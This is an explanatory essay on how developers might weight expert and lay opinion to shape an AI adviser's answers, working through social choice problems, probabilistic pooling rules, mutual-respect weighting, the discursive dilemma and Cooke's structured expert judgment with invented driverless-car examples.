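# Expert and lay opinion as a reference point for an AI system's views, and how to weight groups that disagree

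## Recorded opinion as a reference point for an AI adviser

People ask AI systems for information, judgment and advice, and some of their questions have no settled answer. One proposal is for developers to set or check an advisory system's answers (those of any AI system used in this way) against recorded opinion, meaning the beliefs, votes, rankings or probabilities that researchers, pollsters or governments have collected from identified people or groups. The body of opinion they use is the system's reference point. The idea draws on two older fields. Risk analysts have long combined specialists' judgments where measurements are scarce, for instance on volcanic eruptions or the future number of polar bears. Social choice theory, which goes back to Condorcet's 1785 work on voting, studies how a group can reach a decision from its members' separate views.

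A user might ask a chatbot whether a driverless car whose brakes have failed should spare a child or an elderly person, when it will hit one of them. Both laypeople and experts have recorded opinions on this question. An expert is someone whom others credit with special competence on the question because of training, position or measured performance, and a layperson is someone whose opinion a researcher collects without assuming such competence. The Moral Machine website gathers judgments on such dilemmas. *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, written by the team behind the website and published in Behavioral Scientist, reports that the public largely approved of sparing children over the elderly. A German commission of specialists in ethics, technology and law, formed in 2016 to write guidelines for driverless cars, rejected any discrimination by age.

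The chatbot could respond in at least five ways. It could take a side on the merits. It could follow the commission and answer that age should not count, or follow the majority of the website's visitors and answer that the child should live. It could also give a distributional answer, which reports how opinion divides, and among whom, instead of a single verdict, or it could decline to answer.

Developers have not settled on a single approach. In the January 2026 text of the constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks for professional reticence about the model's own opinions on hot-button issues such as abortion. The model offers balanced perspectives on controversial topics by default, though a business that builds on it can switch this off, for example for debate practice. Expert opinion carries some weight but does not bind the model, because Anthropic also wants it to disagree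 with experts when there is good reason to, and to hold calibrated uncertainty even where that conflicts with official scientific bodies.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's "formal framework for model behavior". The defaults that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* include an objective point of view and a readiness to present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum. These rules don't treat refusal as neutral. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* quotes OpenAI's statement that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda." Before that update, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*, ChatGPT usually took a somewhat mainstream view on delicate topics or refused to answer. A mainstream view is arguably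 already based on other people's opinions, but without a record of whose. A rule to present the whole spectrum doesn't specify how wide the spectrum is or how much room each position should get, and recorded opinion is one way to decide both.

### Which answers anyone can check

How far opinion can guide an answer depends on the kind of question. Some questions have answers that are already known or will be found out, so researchers can score opinions against them. For example, *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum 2020) cites a study that found a driverless car's energy use per mile can vary by 13% depending on its programming. A guess of 10% would be off by three points, and a guess of 40% by 27. Over many such questions, people build up a track record. Probability estimates can also be checked, but one event is not enough to judge them. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance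 of rain on a hundred different days, it should rain on about seventy of them. This match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur is called calibration.

Whether the car should spare the child is a value question, one about what is right, good or worthwhile, and value questions have no agreed answer key. Many philosophers would say they still have true answers, but nobody can produce those answers in a form that everyone else accepts, which makes scoring difficult. As Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) observe in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, no moral theory has enough consensus to serve as the key. A researcher can measure how far the German commission's opinions are from those of the Moral Machine's visitors, but that distance doesn't show which group is mistaken.

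Most policy questions depend on both facts and values. For example, whether the law should require driverless cars to drive in an energy-saving mode depends partly on how much energy the mode saves and how many minutes it adds to a trip, and partly on how much a passenger's time is worth against harm to people outside the car. Researchers can score opinions on the energy and the minutes but not on the trade-off, so they can't score the conclusion either. An engineer's excellent record on energy figures doesn't show any special skill at weighing time against pollution, and someone who gets those figures badly wrong may still have thought hard about the trade-off.

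A question's wording can hide whether its answer depends on a value judgment. The answer to "How many crashes will driverless cars have next year?" can be checked. "Are driverless cars safe enough?" looks similar, but its answer also depends on how much risk is acceptable, which crash statistics can't determine. A developer who wants to give more weight to accurate people first has to separate the factual part of a question from the value judgment.

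### Four uses of one survey

The same opinion data can serve as evidence about the right answer, as a target for a model to predict, as a vote, or as a fact to report. Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people whether the law should require the energy-saving mode, and 600 are in favour and 400 against. Only 100 of the 400 car owners support the rule, compared with 500 of the other 600 respondents. An advisory system could give a different reply for each of the four uses of this data.

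Treated as evidence, the result is only as good as the respondents. Assume, to keep the arithmetic simple, that yes and no start out equally likely to be right, that every respondent has the same chance *p* of picking the right one, and that they all judge independently. Each yes then multiplies the odds in favour of the rule by *p*/(1 − *p*), and each no divides them by the same amount. The 400 opponents cancel 400 of the supporters, which leaves a margin of 200:

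odds that yes is right = (*p*/(1 − *p*))²⁰⁰

If *p* is 51%, the odds are about 3,000 to 1 in favour of the rule. If *p* is 49%, they are about 3,000 to 1 against it, and at exactly 50% the survey provides no information. Real respondents read the same news and talk to one another, so the true odds would be far less extreme. But whether the survey favours the rule still depends on whether *p* is above or below 50%, and nobody can measure *p* for the value part of the question. Baum similarly argues that the claim that crowds give better results is circular unless the standard of "better" comes from outside the crowd. A cautious system that used the survey as evidence would reply that the survey leaves the matter open.

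Developers can avoid this difficulty by training a model to predict what a respondent would answer, then testing it on responses held back from training. These predictions can be checked even when the respondent is speaking about values. In the invented survey, a model that predicts "against" for every car owner is right three times out of four. If a car owner asked about the rule, the model could reply that most car owners oppose it. That is a good prediction, but it becomes misleading if the developer presents the model's accuracy at predicting opinions as accuracy about what the law should be.

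If the survey is counted as a vote, yes wins by 600 to 400 under a simple majority rule, whether or not the 600 are right. If the organisers had required two-thirds, 60% would not be enough. One could also object that the respondents believed they were filling in a questionnaire. People may answer more carefully, or tactically, when they know their answers will decide something.

The result, reported as a fact, is a distributional answer: 60% of those surveyed favour the rule, car owners oppose it by three to one, and everyone else supports it by five to one. These figures hold whatever the right policy is, but an adviser cannot base a recommendation on them alone. They also reflect the faults of the sample, as the Moral Machine's creators acknowledge. Their respondents had chosen to visit a website about driverless cars, and Behavioral Scientist reports their warning that policymakers should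 not take the data as the final word on public preference. The creators want such data to inform policymakers' discussions, and they oppose handing it straight to engineers to code into vehicles.

### Whose views count, how to measure them, how to combine them

All four uses depend on someone having already gathered and combined opinions. Baum, a researcher at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, divides that work into three choices. He writes about designing AI systems that act on society's aggregate ethical views, an approach he calls social choice ethics, but the choices are the same for a system that only gives advice.

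He begins with standing, or whose opinions count. If a driverless car learns how to drive from its occupants, only the occupants have standing. The car may travel faster and pollute more, at the expense of everyone outside it. Deciding who else should have standing is also difficult. Elections exclude children, yet about a quarter of the human population is under fifteen. Future generations could vastly outnumber the living, and no one can survey them. Some would exclude people with violent or antisocial views, but somebody has to define who these people are, and ideas of madness and mental illness have changed a great deal over time.

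Measurement is the procedure for finding out what those with standing think. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. Her car would infer that she values speed if it recorded her driving, but that she values saving energy if it gave her a questionnaire. Either result could be taken as her true view. The problem also affects people who aren't hypocrites. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people value future gains and losses against present ones, in which the measured yearly discount rates ran from −6% to infinity. A negative rate means the future is worth more than the present, and an infinite rate means it is worth nothing. Some of the spread comes from what researchers asked about, such as money or health, but Baum attributes much of it to how they asked.

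One response is to measure what people would think after careful reflection rather than what they think now. Baum doubts that this settles much. Designers would still have to choose between solitary reflection and group discussion, and groups are prone to groupthink and to favouring their own members. Reflection can also lead a person from ordinary moral views to very strange ones.

The remaining choice is how to combine individual views into one. Majority voting can fail to produce a clear winner even with three people, a problem known as Condorcet's paradox. Suppose one person ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. By two votes to one, the group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so whichever option it picks, a majority would prefer a different one. Asking how strongly people feel can break the cycle, but the designer then needs a way to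 compare strength of feeling between people, and some people hold values that they refuse to trade for anything else. If the opinions are probabilities, the designer has to choose which kind of average to use.

Baum argues that a designer can't leave all this to the process itself, because every process starts with some people in it and some rule for counting them. In the United States and elsewhere, for example, women first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them. He concludes that society has no single aggregate view for a machine to discover. Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) cites him for the judgment that social choice seems unable to settle these deeper questions. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik go further, arguing that moving from moral theory to aggregating preferences relocates the moral judgment, often to a place where it is harder to see.

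The argument shows that designers cannot keep their own values out entirely, but consulting people may still reduce how far they impose their views, as Seth Baum himself allows. The alternatives also depend on designers' values. A designer who builds in a fixed ethical theory, for example, must still decide whether future people count. The more practical worry is that designers could hide their influence. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) describes how a designer could rig each of the choices, by giving standing only to allies, asking loaded questions, or grouping people as a gerrymandered electoral map does. An outsider who sees only the combined result would be unlikely to notice.

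Panels of risk specialists, models trained on crowd judgments and assemblies of citizens look very different, but each reflects decisions about whose views count (standing), how to measure those views and how to combine them (aggregation). This section compares the cases below by those decisions.

### Where weights come from

Much of the dispute over aggregation concerns weight, the share of influence that a person or group has on the combined result. Weights sum to one, so more for one group always means less for another. They usually come from one of the following sources:

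- Equality between groups. Each group gets the same share, however many members it has. The United States Senate works this way, with two senators for every state, under a compromise of 1787 meant to protect the smaller ones.
- Group size. Each group's share follows its numbers, which amounts to one person, one vote.
- Track record. People whose past answers to checkable questions came closest to the truth get more.
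- Esteem among peers. Specialists rate or nominate one another, and those with the higher standing among colleagues get more.
- Stake in the outcome. Those whom the decision affects most get more.

The choice of weights can reverse a result. In the invented survey, weighting car owners and others by their numbers (0.4 and 0.6) gives 60% support for the energy-saving rule. Weighting the two groups equally gives about 54%. If the organisers decide that car owners have the larger stake, because the rule would bind them, and give them a weight of 0.7, support drops to 42.5% and the rule loses its majority. This happens once car owners' weight reaches four-sevenths. People who live beside busy roads could also claim the larger stake, and the organisers can't use the survey to decide between the claims.

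Some people's views get more weight without anyone intending it. Baum notes that markets give more weight to wealthier people's values. Persistence can have the same effect. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, learned from the Twitter users who interacted with it, and a vocal minority who did so repeatedly taught it to produce obscenities that many other people did not want. Baum calls this a principle of "vote early and often" and suggests that giving each individual an equal say might have produced better results.

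## Rules for combining the opinions of two groups

Suppose a chatbot's users ask how likely a driverless car's energy-saving mode is to cut its energy use by at least 10%, and the developer wants the chatbot to answer with a single probability. A pollster asks 50 engineers, who count as experts by training, and 950 laypeople. Every engineer says 0.9 and every layperson says 0.4. Opinions within real groups vary, but these invented figures make it easy to see how each rule handles a disagreement between groups.

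A pooling function is a rule that combines several people's probabilities into one. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) compares three of them and argues that none suits every purpose. Equal weights are natural if a group wants a figure that represents its members fairly. If it wants the figure best supported by its members' knowledge, there is little reason to give the uninformed as much weight as the informed. It also matters whether people formed their opinions from the same evidence.

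### Averaging the probabilities

Linear pooling takes the weighted arithmetic average. If *a* is the experts' weight, the public's is 1 − *a*, and

combined probability = *a* × 0.9 + (1 − *a*) × 0.4

With equal weights for the two groups, the combined probability is 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.65. If weight follows head count, the experts get 50/1,000, or 0.05, and the result is 0.045 + 0.38 = 0.425. The fifty engineers, though unanimous, then move the answer only 2.5 percentage points from the public's 0.40. They would need a weight above 0.2 for the chatbot to call the claim more likely than not.

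Mathematicians proved in the early 1980s that when there are more than two possible outcomes, linear pooling is the only rule with both unanimity preservation and eventwise independence. Unanimity preservation means that if everyone holds the same opinions, the group holds them too. Eventwise independence means that the combined probability of an event depends only on the probabilities people gave to that event.

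Dietrich and List describe practical advantages of eventwise independence. A panel can deal with one event at a time, and whoever sets the questions can't change the combined answer to one of them by adding or dropping others. Suppose the pollster also asks how likely it is that the saving will be less than 10%, and how likely that there will be none. The engineers give a probability of 0.09 to a smaller saving and 0.01 to none, while the public gives 0.06 and 0.54. Linear pooling with equal weights still gives the original claim a probability of 0.65.

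The same property can throw away useful information. Kyburg and Pittarelli (2013), in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, imagine a man who phones two professors to ask whether Richard Nixon's legal residence is in New Jersey or California. To test their soundness, he also asks whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. One professor gives New Jersey 0.85 and is certain that Nixon is human. The other gives New Jersey 0.9 and is certain that he isn't. Someone who pools only the residence figures has no reason to treat the professors differently. (Kyburg and Pittarelli allow that people who believe in extraterrestrials might be good at keeping track of the celebrities they suspect.)

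Linear pooling has to use the same weights for every event, which makes it hard to trust people more on the subjects they know best. Suppose the developer gives the engineers a weight of 0.8 on the 10% claim, because they have studied it, but only 0.5 on the other two outcomes. The combined probabilities are then 0.80, 0.075 and 0.275, which add up to 1.15. They should add up to 1, because exactly one of the three outcomes must happen.

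### Averaging the odds

Geometric pooling, also called logarithmic pooling, multiplies where linear pooling adds. It takes the weighted geometric average of the probabilities for each possible outcome and then rescales the results so that they sum to one. With equal weights, each average is a square root:

- claim true: √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.600
- claim false: √(0.1 × 0.6) = 0.245
- combined probability = 0.600 / (0.600 + 0.245) = 0.71

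The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so the experts' 0.9 gives odds of 9 and the public's 0.4 gives odds of 2/3. Geometric pooling with equal weights takes the geometric average of these odds, √(9 × 2/3) = 2.45, which corresponds to a probability of 0.71. This is higher than the linear average of 0.65 because the experts are more confident that the claim is true (9 to 1) than the public is that it's false (3 to 2). With weights by head count, the geometric result is 0.43, almost the same as the linear one, so in this example the choice of weights affects the result far more than the choice of average.

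Geometric pooling preserves unanimity but lacks eventwise independence. When the pollster splits "less than 10%" into a smaller saving and no saving, the geometric averages for the three outcomes are 0.600, 0.073 and 0.073, and the claim's combined probability rises from 0.71 to 0.80, although neither group has changed its mind about the claim. The groups disagree about what would happen if the claim were false, so each alternative gets a low probability from one of them. This lowers the averages for the alternatives, and rescaling all three averages to sum to 1 then gives the claim a larger share.

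This sensitivity to low probabilities can be a strength. In an example from Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, sees nothing and gives it a probability of 0.04%, splitting the rest evenly between the other two. A second expert does the same after looking under the second bed. The monster is almost certainly under the third, and geometric pooling gives that bed about 95%. Linear pooling leaves it at 50%, where each expert had it. But anyone who gives an outcome zero probability, carelessly or on purpose, forces its geometric pool to zero. If the public gave the 10% claim no chance, the pool would be zero however sure the engineers were. The usual definition therefore requires every opinion to give every outcome some probability.

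The main theoretical argument for geometric pooling is about how it handles new evidence. Suppose a test report is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, anyone who reads it should triple their odds that the claim is true. The developer could pool the groups' old opinions and then update the result, or let both groups read the report and then pool their new opinions.

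| With equal weights | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.65 has odds of 1.86; tripled, 5.57, or 0.85 | Experts move to 0.96 and the public to 0.67; average 0.82 |
| Geometric | Odds of 2.45; tripled, 7.35, or 0.88 | Odds of 27 and 2; √(27 × 2) = 7.35, or 0.88 |

A pooling rule is called externally Bayesian if it gives the same result whether the groups update on new evidence before or after their opinions are pooled. Geometric pooling has this property because its weights sum to one. The report triples each group's odds, so it multiplies the pooled odds by √3 × √3 = 3. Linear pooling lacks the property, so someone who wanted a higher figure could gain three percentage points by holding the report back until after the pooling. Dietrich, in *A theory of Bayesian groups*, treats this as a "death penalty" for averaging probabilities if one accepts that a group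 should update as a rational individual does. Someone who wants the figure only to represent the two groups fairly has less reason to object, since that figure isn't meant to be anybody's belief.

### Adding up the evidence

Averaging two people's conclusions makes sense when they have seen the same evidence, but when they have seen different evidence, the average can be less extreme than their combined evidence supports. Neyman illustrates this with a coin whose bias is completely unknown. Two experts each see one flip come up heads, and each concludes that the probability of heads tomorrow is 2/3. That is also the right combined answer if they saw the same flip, but if they saw separate flips, the group has seen two heads and the right answer is 3/4. Linear and geometric pooling give 2/3 in both cases.

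Multiplicative pooling deals with separate evidence by multiplying the odds without taking a root. If both groups started from an even prior, meaning a probability of 0.5 before they saw any evidence,

combined odds = 9 × 2/3 = 6, and the combined probability = 6/7 = 0.86

The rule, by design, does not preserve unanimity. If the engineers and the public had both reached 0.9 from separate evidence, their combined odds would be 81 to 1, or a probability of 0.99. Dietrich and List make the same point about a panel of climate experts who each start from a much lower probability and reach 0.9 using private information. They argue that the panel should be more confident than its members because together the experts know more than any one of them.

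The combined probability depends heavily on what the groups believed before seeing any evidence. Suppose both had given the claim a probability of 0.2, or odds of 1/4. The public's evidence would then favour the claim, since it raised the public's probability to 0.4. To avoid counting the shared prior twice, the developer divides the product of the two groups' odds by the prior odds. This gives 6 ÷ 1/4 = 24, or a probability of 0.96, which is higher than either group's. The same two survey answers can therefore support 0.86 or 0.96, and a pollster who records only the answers can't tell which.

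Dietrich and List prove that only the multiplicative rules have "individualwise Bayesianity", which means that the result is the same whether one member learns something before the pooling or the whole group learns it afterwards. If only the engineers read the test report before the pooling, their odds rise to 27, and multiplying by the other group's odds of 2/3 gives 18, a probability of 0.95. If everyone learns of the report afterwards, the combined odds of 6 triple, which also gives 18. Geometric pooling lacks this property, since it gives 0.81 in the first case and 0.88 in the second. However, if both groups read the same report before the pooling, multiplicative pooling counts it twice and gives 0.98.

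Multiplicative pooling has another advantage for an adviser who consults people one after another, which is that the order doesn't affect the result. If the adviser instead starts at 0.5 and splits the difference with each group in turn, whoever speaks last has the most influence. Hearing the experts first leads to 0.70 and then 0.55, while hearing the public first leads to 0.45 and then 0.675. Multiplicative pooling gives 0.86 in either order. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, show more generally that when a revised opinion on one matter carries over to others by Jeffrey conditionalization, a standard updating rule, multiplicative pooling is the only standard pooling rule for which the order never matters.

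Multiplying odds is a mistake when the opinions aren't separate evidence. If the developer multiplied the odds of all 1,000 respondents instead of the two groups', the odds against the claim would be a number 120 digits long. This is far too extreme because, as with the survey in the previous section, the respondents share news. Even separate observations may not be independent enough to multiply. In the coin example, multiplying the odds would give a probability of 0.8, above the correct 3/4, because both flips bear on tomorrow's result only through what they reveal about the same coin.

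Most real groups share some evidence and have some of their own, so forecasters often pool geometrically and then push the result further from the starting point, which they call extremizing. According to Neyman, geometric pooling typically does better than linear pooling on real-world data, and extremizing improves it further. He cites a 2014 study that got good results with weights that summed to two instead of one. For two sources that start from an even prior, pooling with such weights is the same as multiplicative pooling. He also warns that linear averaging often beats more sophisticated methods, which tend to fit the quirks of past data.

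The engineers may already know everything the public knows about the energy-saving mode, and more, a case that none of these formulas handles well. If so, the public's 0.4 adds no information, and the best estimate is 0.9. A developer who wants accuracy would then need a reason to include the public, such as evidence that engineers are overconfident or that drivers know how people really use the mode. If the developer instead wants a fair summary of opinion, no such reason is needed, and linear pooling would be a reasonable choice.

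### Weights from mutual respect

The formulas don't specify where the weights come from. Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner, building on work by the statistician Morris DeGroot, proposed that the members of a group set the weights by saying how much they respect one another's judgment, rather than by relying on track records. *Resolving Disagreement Through Mutual Respect* (Martini, Sprenger and Colyvan, 2012) examines the method in detail.

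Each member divides a total weight of one among all members, including themselves, and then replaces their opinion with the weighted average. Suppose the experts' opinion starts at 0.9 and the public's at 0.4. The experts give themselves a weight of 0.9 and the public 0.1, while the public gives each group 0.5. After one round, the experts move to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85, and the public moves to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65. They still disagree, so they average again with the same weights.

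| Round | Experts | Public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.900 | 0.400 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.850 | 0.650 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.830 | 0.750 | 0.080 |
| 3 | 0.822 | 0.790 | 0.032 |
| 4 | 0.819 | 0.806 | 0.013 |

Each round shrinks the gap to two-fifths of its previous size, and the opinions converge on about 0.82. Linear pooling of the original opinions gives the same result with weights of 5/6 for the experts and 1/6 for the public. These are the weights that another round of averaging would leave unchanged. If *a* is the experts' weight, they keep 0.9 of it and receive half of the public's weight, so *a* = 0.9*a* + 0.5(1 − *a*), which gives *a* = 5/6.

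With two groups, the experts' settled weight can be calculated directly by dividing the share that the public gives away by the total that both groups give away: 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 5/6. The group that gives away less therefore has more influence. If the experts had given the public 0.01 instead of 0.1, their settled weight would have risen to 0.98, even though they had learned nothing new about energy use. If instead both groups had kept 0.9 for themselves, their settled weights would have been equal and the result would have been 0.65.

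Why should weights that arise in this way track competence? Lehrer's answer was that refusing to average amounts to giving everyone else a weight of zero, which is dogmatism. Martini and colleagues reply that this argument applies only to people who have already accepted the model. They think it makes some sense to move towards the view of someone whose judgment one respects, since it is odd to trust a person on a subject and then ignore their view. But this doesn't explain why the average should be linear, or why people should repeat it. In the second round, the engineers learn only that the public has moved towards them, which gives them no new information about energy use, so they end up using the same information again and again.

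The rounds can also stand for different kinds of expertise. The first set of weights then reflects how much people know about the subject, the second how well they recognise who knows about it, the third how well they recognise good judges of experts, and so on. This avoids the repetition, but nobody can hold sensible opinions about the tenth level, and the model doesn't make the higher levels count for less. Another problem is that research on expert judgment, cited by Martini and colleagues, mostly found no positive correlation between how expert people seem to others and how well they perform.

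The lecture slides *Is Rational Disagreement Possible?* (2014) describe a more encouraging result by the economists Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson. In a large network, repeated averaging leads to the truth if no group has too much influence and people's first estimates scatter evenly around the true value. The second condition is hard to meet. Americans, for example, systematically overestimate how much of the federal budget goes to foreign aid, and only 4% know that it is less than 1%. Averaging would not remove an error that most people share, however much they respect each other's opinions. For a claim that is either true or false, the condition is practically impossible to meet, because any average of probabilities below one is also below one.

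If each group gives the other's opinion no weight, the experts stay at 0.9 and the public at 0.4, no matter how many rounds they go through. Lehrer would say that they form two separate communities, and the method has no way of combining them. If only the experts refuse to give weight to the other group, the public gradually moves to 0.9, so the experts' opinion gets all the weight. Something similar to the first case happens in a variant by Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause, in which people listen only to those whose opinions are already close to their own. If close means within 0.3, the two groups, which are 0.5 apart, never begin to converge. This is a serious limitation for a developer, because disagreements are hardest to settle between groups that distrust each other.

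Martini and colleagues think the method works better for disagreements about values. A weight can then express how much someone cares about another person's wishes, and nobody has to show that it tracks the truth. If one friend holds out for Thai food when the group is choosing a restaurant, the others may reasonably infer that she feels strongly and give way. That inference is less plausible between an industry and its neighbours, where holding out may show only that one side cares little about the other.

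### Majorities that accept the premises and reject the conclusion

Policy questions add a difficulty even when everyone reasons soundly. Suppose the developer asks three groups, each with one vote, whether the law should require the energy-saving mode. All three agree that it should if and only if the mode would save at least 10% of the energy and a saving of that size would be worth the longer trips. The groups vote as follows.

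| | The mode saves at least 10% | That would be worth the longer trips | The law should require it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Car owners | Yes | No | No |
| Roadside residents | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every row except the bottom one is consistent. This problem is called the discursive dilemma. A chatbot that followed majority opinion on every question would tell users that the mode saves enough energy, that the saving justifies the delay, and that the law shouldn't require the mode.

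One reply is to combine opinions only on the premises and derive the conclusion from them. The philosopher Philip Pettit called this the "collectivization of reason", and *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized* (Dietrich and List, 2014) extends it to probabilities. In the example, the chatbot would report that the law should require the mode. Its answers would be consistent, and users who disagreed could see which premise to challenge. The method also prevents what economists call spurious unanimity, where people agree on a conclusion for incompatible reasons.

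The chatbot would then recommend a policy that two of the three groups reject. With a third premise, it could recommend a policy that they all reject. Suppose the law should require the mode only if the first two premises hold and a legal requirement would work better than a subsidy, and each group rejects a different one of these three premises. Each premise then has a two-to-one majority, so the chatbot would recommend the requirement, although no group supports it.

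Somebody also has to decide what counts as a premise. Dietrich and List acknowledge that no purely formal test separates basic claims from derived ones. "The mode saves at least 10%" could be a conclusion from claims about motors and traffic, and using those claims as the premises instead might change the result. A developer who wanted a particular answer could look for a set of premises that produces it.

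When the groups give probabilities instead of votes, the two procedures no longer contradict each other outright, but they still give different results. Suppose the pollster asks about a second fact, whether the mode would add less than two minutes to an average trip, and again the experts say 0.9 and the public 0.4. Both groups regard the two facts as unrelated, so the experts give the two together a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the public gives them 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Averaging these figures gives 0.485, whereas averaging the groups' probabilities for each fact first and then multiplying gives 0.65 × 0.65, or about 0.42.

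The figure of 0.485 implies that the two facts are connected. Someone who relied on the averages and then learned that the mode saved 10% would raise the probability of a short delay from 0.65 to 0.75, although both groups think the two are unrelated. Kyburg and Pittarelli consider this a serious fault, because judgments of independence often rest on solid knowledge of causes. Dietrich and List are less concerned, pointing out that geometric and multiplicative pooling also fail to preserve independence in general (though both would preserve it in this example), and that only independence with a causal basis is worth preserving. The connection may even be reasonable, since a large saving would show that the experts had been right about one thing, which is some reason to trust them about the delay.

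Combining opinions premise by premise is particularly useful for an advisory system because the developer can weight the groups differently on each premise. The engineers could get most of the weight on how much energy the mode saves, while everyone gets equal weight on whether the saving is worth the time. Different weights caused trouble earlier because the three outcomes excluded one another. Here they can't produce a contradiction, because any probability for the factual premise is compatible with any level of support for the value premise. If the premises were logically connected, the developer would lose this freedom. Dietrich and List show that, with certain connections and a unanimity requirement, probabilities on the premises must be pooled linearly, with the same weights for every premise. Under similar conditions, the only way to combine yes-or-no judgments is dictatorship, in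 which one member decides everything.

### What a single number leaves out

Suppose two panels of 100 people estimate the probability that the 10% claim is true. On the first, everyone says 0.5 because nobody has any idea. On the second, 50 people say 0.95 and 50 say 0.05. With equal weights and an even prior, linear, geometric and multiplicative pooling all return 0.5 for both panels.

The difference matters when new evidence arrives. If the test report that triples everyone's odds comes out, every member of the unsure panel moves from 0.5 to 0.75. On the divided panel, the believers move from 0.95 to 0.98 and the doubters from 0.05 to 0.14, so the linear average rises only to 0.56. The divided panel would need much more evidence of this kind than the unsure panel to settle the matter. A chatbot given only the 0.5 couldn't tell a user whether the panel was unsure or divided.

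Relying on the average can also lead to a choice that nobody on the panel would make. Suppose a government can require the mode, leave it optional or run a small trial. Requiring it is worth 10 points if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Leaving it optional is worth 0 if the claim is true and 10 if it is false. The trial is worth 6 either way. At a probability of 0.5, the first two options are each worth 5 on average, so everyone on the unsure panel would choose the trial. On the divided panel, the believers expect 9.5 points from requiring the mode and the doubters expect 9.5 from leaving it optional, so nobody puts the trial first. Kyburg and Pittarelli construct a similar case and conclude that one should keep the set of opinions people actually hold, without adding the averages between them. A politician could still defend the trial as a compromise, but that argument requires knowing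 that the panel is divided.

A developer can avoid some of this loss by reporting both figures, 0.9 for the engineers and 0.4 for the public, without weighting them. Even then, the public's figure may hide a division. Every layperson in this example said 0.4, but in a real survey the figure would usually be an average, and the average would also be 0.4 if 380 people were certain the claim is true and 570 were certain it's false.

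## Structured expert judgment, where weights are earned on questions with known answers

Pooling formulas need weights, and weights based on mutual respect may reflect reputation more than knowledge. In 1988 the mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed testing experts on questions from their own field and giving more weight to those who do well. Analysts have since used his method, the classical model, in more than a hundred panels, on subjects from volcanic eruptions to food poisoning.

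Each panel answers two kinds of question. Target questions are the ones the client needs answered and existing data can't settle. Calibration questions have answers that the experts don't know but the analyst knows or will learn during the study. For example, a panel for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had to estimate how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

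For each question, an expert gives three numbers, her 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. She thinks the true value has a 5% chance of being below the lowest number, an even chance of being below the middle one (her median), and a 5% chance of being above the highest. The outer two form her 90% range.

### Scoring one expert

Suppose an analyst has unpublished test results for ten driverless cars. The analyst asks a panel of engineers to estimate the percentage by which the energy-saving mode cuts each car's energy use. One engineer answers as follows.

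| Car | 5% | 50% | 95% | True value | Position of true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 10 | 16 | 12 | Upper middle |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 10 | Lower middle |
| 3 | 8 | 14 | 20 | 23 | Above range |
| 4 | 5 | 11 | 17 | 7 | Lower middle |
| 5 | 9 | 15 | 21 | 17 | Upper middle |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | 16 | 3 | Below range |
| 7 | 7 | 13 | 19 | 18 | Upper middle |
| 8 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 21 | Above range |
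| 9 | 10 | 16 | 22 | 14 | Lower middle |
| 10 | 5 | 11 | 17 | 13 | Upper middle |

Her three numbers divide the possible values into four intervals with probabilities of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. Of the ten true values, 1, 3, 4 and 2 fell into these intervals. Cooke, in *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, measures the mismatch with

mismatch = 2*N* × Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ)

where *N* is the number of questions, *s*ᵢ is the share of true values that fell into interval *i*, and *p*ᵢ is the probability the expert gave it. For this engineer,

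20 × [0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.45) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.05)] = 3.56

Her statistical accuracy is the probability that someone whose stated probabilities were correct would do at least this badly by chance. A standard approximation, the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, gives 0.31. The score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. It measures calibration, so a median doesn't raise the score just by being close to the true value.

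An expert could score well on accuracy by giving very wide ranges, so the model also scores informativeness. It compares her answers with a background distribution, usually a uniform one, which covers all the panel's answers and the true value plus an extra 10% at each end. Suppose the answers and true values for every car run from 2.5 to 27.5, so that the background covers 0 to 30. If *r*ᵢ is the share of that span taken up by interval *i*,

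information = Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*r*ᵢ)

For Car 1, each middle interval covers 6 of the 30 points, or 0.2 of the span, while the outer ones cover 0.13 and 0.47. The sum is 0.57, and her average over the ten cars is 0.56. Her weight, before the analyst rescales the panel's weights to sum to one, is the product of the two scores:

weight = accuracy × information = 0.31 × 0.56 = 0.17, or zero if her accuracy is below a cut-off

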